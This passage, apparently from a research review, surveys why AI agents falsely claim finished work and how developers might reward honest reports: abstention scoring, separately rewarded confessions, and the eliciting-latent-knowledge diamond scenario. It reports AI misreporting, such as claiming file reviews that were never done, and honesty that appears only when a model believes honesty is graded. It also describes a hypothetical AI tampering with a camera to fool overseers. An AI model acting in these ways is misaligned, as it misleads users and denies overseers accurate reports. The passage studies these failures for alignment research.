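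Models may also be imitating people. People usually write a summary of their work once they have finished it, so a model that has learned from such summaries may produce one at the end of any long job, whether or not the job is complete. False reports would then appear before any reinforcement learning. Imitation could explain where the behaviour comes from, but it is less helpful in explaining why GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking claimed success at such different rates, since both must have learned from a great many such summaries.

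Smyth and colleagues raise another explanation, in which reward matters but never favoured a false report. If the training tasks were short enough that the model always did the work it reported, reporting completion and completing the work would have earned the same reward, and the model could have learned either. The difference would show only when someone gave it a job so tedious that claiming to have done it was much easier than doing it. Better graders would not prevent this, because they would have had no false reports to catch during training. The developer would have to add long, tedious tasks to the training.

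Researchers would need a controlled comparison of training to separate these explanations. The simulated booking task provided such a comparison, and its results pointed to reward, though only for a small model with simulated users. Neither Advani nor Smyth and colleagues made such a comparison with the agents they tested. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues which suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, and that this sometimes makes them less honest.

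The most direct evidence available comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company traced false claims by o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025, to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI gave the model impossible tasks in training and rewarded it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the file reviews came out after that change, but they still claimed a full review in 48 per cent of the runs in which they had missed a file. Without a version of GPT-5.6 trained the old way for comparison, it is impossible to know whether the change lowered that figure.

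## Rewarding a report for being honest

When OpenAI rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, the models' reports were easy to judge because any claim of success had to be false. On ordinary tasks, a developer needs a way to tell whether a report is honest before rewarding it. The method depends on whether the developer has the right answer, only a record of what the model did, or no way to check at all.

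### Points for "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. The paper argues that they persist because tests reward models for guessing, much as exams reward students for it.

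The guesses themselves begin in the first stage of training, before anyone rewards anything. Imagine a list of plausible statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half of them false ones picked at random. A model can sort the list by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \geq 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

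where err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, *m* the share of the list it sorts wrongly, |V|/|E| the ratio of valid statements to false ones, and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. (A well-calibrated forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance is right on 70 per cent of such days.) If a birthday never appears in the training data, the model can recognise it no better than a coin toss would, so *m* is about one half. Each person has 364 wrong dates, which makes |V|/|E| tiny, so a well-calibrated model that names a date will almost always name a wrong one. By a related result, if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage.

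Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests give no credit for that, so even a guess that is unlikely to be right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but they think "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

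A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. Developers use accuracy scores to choose their data, methods and finished models, so a test can favour guessing even if nobody uses it as a training reward.

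The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when *p* is greater than *t* and negative when *p* is smaller, so answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

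| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The first row is ordinary grading. The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. The *Nature* version also describes an equivalent rule that is easier to explain, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. If leaving a question blank earns 75 per cent of the credit, it makes sense to answer only when you are more than 75 per cent sure.

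Stating the rule lets one model serve different purposes. It can guess more freely at the meaning of an acronym, where an error does little harm, than at the weight limit for a lift, where an error could kill someone. If the penalty is hidden, the model can't adjust to it and will do badly on some tests, whether it tends to guess or to hold back. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of mainstream benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate test of hallucination has little influence when many other tests reward guessing.

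Like the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues studied, this method works only where the developer knows which answers are wrong. Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which may mark a bluff as correct. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the three categories are crude. A good adviser might hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, and some mistakes are far worse than others.

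### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model also needs some ability to estimate how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule, points out that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model has this ability. Models do have some of the information they need. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it gave its answers, and found that this confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as alternatives such as the difficulty of the question.

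Using that confidence to follow a stated threshold seems much harder. For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They first tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

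*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that after the scoring rule was added to the questions, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at 0.75 and 0.9, each scored lower than it would have by refusing every question. At 0.75, this means that each gave fewer than three right answers for every wrong one.

Moon's own experiments suggest that abstention can rise for reasons unrelated to the threshold. The main tests used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at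 the higher threshold, although the rule requires them to abstain more.

Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed the models an answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The threshold still made almost no difference. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. The larger models in Kalai and colleagues' study did respond to the threshold, so Moon's models may have failed partly because they were smaller.

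A developer could instead ask the model how confident it is and let ordinary software apply the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) provides some support for this. The researchers told models the penalty for a wrong answer but not the threshold it implied. According to Moon, the models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the penalty, but applying the right threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved their scores. Moon's version of this method also worked at a threshold of 0.5. But when Moon calibrated the confidence scores on one set of questions and used them on another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than offering "I abstain" as a reply.

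Developers can also use the rule as a reward in training, but the results so far are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an attempt by Wu and colleagues, who varied the threshold during training and included it in each prompt. Their models hallucinated about as often at high thresholds as at low ones. Mohamadi and colleagues have argued that a single model of limited capacity cannot do its best under every penalty at once. Moon also cites work in which training with an option to abstain taught models to abstain every time. This happens because a model that is right less often than the threshold requires loses points on average when it answers, so training makes it answer less often. Once it stops answering, it gives no right answers for the reward to reinforce.

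### A separate report with its own reward

People seldom have correct answers to compare an agent's work with. But a developer usually has a record of what the agent did, and can use it to check a statement such as "I read every file" without knowing whether the agent's conclusions were sound.

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to add a separate report, which they called a confession, after their main answer. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) explains that the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the method had a low false negative rate, meaning the confessions seldom missed misbehaviour.

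If the confession is rewarded separately from the answer, the assistant can admit a fault without losing reward. In the earlier booking example, admitting the error lost the assistant 0.7 points. With separate rewards, it keeps its high rating for claiming success, whatever it confesses. But the customer still reads that the booking went through, because the incentive to say so hasn't changed. Confessions are therefore more useful to a developer looking for misbehaviour than to a customer who sees only the answer.

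The incentive also depends on the judge who decides whether a confession is honest. Suppose that the model has misbehaved, and that a report earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. If the judge wrongly rejects an honest confession with probability *e*, honesty earns 1 − *e* on average. If the judge accepts a dishonest one with probability *q*, dishonesty earns *q*. Honesty pays when

$$1 - e > q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e + q < 1$$

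A judge who accepts half of all reports without reading them has *e* = *q* = 0.5, and so rewards honest and dishonest reports equally. The table applies the formula that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy to a model that confesses to 10 per cent of its misbehaviour before training, with an optimisation pressure of β = 5.

| Judge | *e* | *q* | *e* + *q* | Share confessed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
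| Careful | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 91% |
| Often too suspicious | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 58% |
| Ignores the evidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Easily misled | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 6% |

The judge can therefore make many mistakes and still reward honesty, as long as its two error rates add up to less than 1. But after one training run in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the evaluators' two error rates added up to about 1.17, though they were judging answers, not confessions. If people judged confessions that badly, training would teach a model to hide its faults.

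A judge with a reliable record should do much better. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), language models compared a reporter's statements with a verified record and decided whether the reporter was lying. In one situation, Alibaba's Qwen 32B recognised 93 per cent of the liars and cleared 84 per cent of the honest reporters. These rates correspond to *q* = 0.07 and *e* = 0.16, which would give a strong incentive to be honest. The larger Qwen 72B cleared only 62 per cent of the honest reporters in the same situation.

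An overly suspicious judge causes a different problem when the model has done nothing wrong and honestly reports that it has nothing to confess. If the judge rejected 38 per cent of these reports, as Qwen 72B's result suggests it might, but accepted 70 per cent of invented confessions, the two error rates would add up to 1.08, and training would teach the model to confess to things it hadn't done. A developer would have to measure the judge's errors on well-behaved runs as well as bad ones.

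Another concern is that OpenAI's method trains the same network that writes the answers. *Split Personality Training* points out that this could in theory make the model worse at its main task. The paper's method puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights. The developer switches these off while the model writes its answer, so training the reporter cannot change that answer.

Training models to be honest in simple cases may carry over to harder ones. *Split Personality Training* describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also became more likely to admit to hidden goals in adversarial tests. Asking for a separate report without training seems less effective. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* tested this in a scenario about hiding an unfinished tool call.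 The model wrote a structured record alongside its answer, but the record mirrored the prose, so it was not an independent check.

A model may also learn to be honest only when it expects someone to grade its honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers gave two versions of a model from the o3 family opposite beliefs about its grader. One version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty. The other believed that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. When a checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promises in 9 per cent of cases, far less often than when it believed the opposite. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers warn that this kind of honesty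 may disappear if the model realises that nobody is monitoring it. A request for a confession makes it obvious that someone is grading honesty, so honest confessions are weak evidence that the model is honest elsewhere.

### When nobody can check the report

A judge can catch a false confession only if the judge can see evidence of the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to consider what happens when the judge can't. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. For each sequence of actions it might take, the system predicts what the vault's camera will show. It then carries out a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly.

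Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the video alone. One sequence might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The two videos look the same, so people give them the same rating. The grasping robot fooled people in the same way, but here thick white lines on the picture would not expose the deception.

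To predict what a tampered camera will show, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, because the system uses it without reporting it. The obvious way to obtain it is to add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, hoping it will also answer truthfully in cases they can't judge.

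Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, while the human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thief comes | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
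| A thief takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, and in those cases the reporters give the same answers and earn the same rewards. More optimisation pressure therefore does not favour either reporter. Which one training produces will depend on something else, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

If people make mistakes in the labels, training favours the human simulator. Suppose tampering fools them in 2 of every 100 training cases. The human simulator then matches all 100 labels, while the direct translator matches 98 and loses reward on the other two, where its answers are correct and the labels are wrong.

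Some remedies from simpler cases don't work here. Hindsight feedback helps when a customer discovers that a vacuum cleaner has no filter, but nobody will ever discover the theft if the fake picture is good enough. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe, and that model answers yes. Extra cameras would catch more tampering, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

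The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the report, later held a prize competition for solutions. One approach in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn that reward without telling the truth, by varying its answers in some way unrelated to the theft.

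Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that both the system and the people reason with neat networks of causes and effects. Real models are messier, and they don't claim that training would usually produce the human simulator. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so one plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal. Someone who only wants a method that usually works could reasonably try the simple one first, but they would have trouble telling whether it had worked, because both reporters would pass every test that people can check.

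### A predictor with nobody to please

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to remove the evaluator's approval from training. His nonprofit, LawZero, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training an assistant to please people teaches it to "care" about the consequences of its own words, and that sycophancy is one result. LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor whose only task is to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

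*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed version. The developer first converts the training data into two kinds of statement. Direct measurements, proofs and computed results count as facts, and everything else is recorded as something somebody said. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes the statement that this claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's web page in 2025. The predictor treats it as a fact that the society said this, but has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

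The estimate follows Bayes' rule, which weighs a claim by how much more likely people are to make it when it is true. Suppose that 30 per cent of business plans are sound. One adviser praises 95 per cent of sound plans and 90 per cent of unsound ones. Another praises 90 per cent of sound plans and 10 per cent of unsound ones. After the first adviser praises a plan, the probability that it is sound is

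$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.3}{0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.90 \times 0.7} \approx 0.31$$

After the second adviser's praise, it is 0.79. A model that imitated advisers would learn to praise plans. This kind of predictor would instead learn that the first adviser's praise is almost no evidence that a plan is good.

Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing that happens after people see a prediction can influence which predictor the developer keeps. This excludes rewarding the predictor based on users' ratings and choosing between finished versions by how well they do with users, as OpenAI did with its A/B test in April 2025. The predictor can still estimate how people would react to an answer, but training doesn't reward it for answers they like.

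By "honest", Bengio and colleagues mean calibrated and not strategic, so an honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor. They also give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. It limits the probability of this to

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data about equally well, before training favours any of them. C_bad is the most that training could multiply that share by. As an illustration, if one in a million were dangerous and training could make them at most 100 times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but does not measure either.

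The human simulator is still a problem. When someone asks the predictor whether a plan is sound, they need to know whether it is sound, not whether most sources would call it sound. In fields such as mathematics, the training data contain enough proven facts to establish the difference. In most other fields, the data consist almost entirely of things people said. Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever somebody asserts X. They expect the system to favor this explanation because one fact can account for many people's statements. But a widely shared mistake can also account for them. The paper lists that expectation among the assumptions that experiments have yet to confirm.

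Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of latent knowledge. The system has to state the intermediate claims behind its more elaborate predictions, and training penalises it if the probabilities it gives those claims are inconsistent. This should expose knowledge the system can put into words, but the system might also hold information it cannot express. The researchers reply that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. This would make it fit the data worse, and nothing in training would reward the pattern. The argument addresses large, coordinated deceptions and offers less protection against a single wrong answer about a diamond.

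The paper specifies what converting data into facts and claims must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished method for doing it. Someone also has to decide which measurements count as facts, and the predictor would treat any that were wrongly included as certain. In an introduction to his interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory. They also think it could arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

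Wiblin describes another objection, that people want agents that act for them, whereas Scientist AI only makes predictions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could be used to train an agent on top of the predictor, with similar guarantees. The 2026 safety case covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of such agents for other work. It also suggests a cheaper experiment, in which researchers would train an ordinary language model further with the new objective and the converted data. They could then test whether it became more honest than models trained in the usual way, at least on questions people can check.
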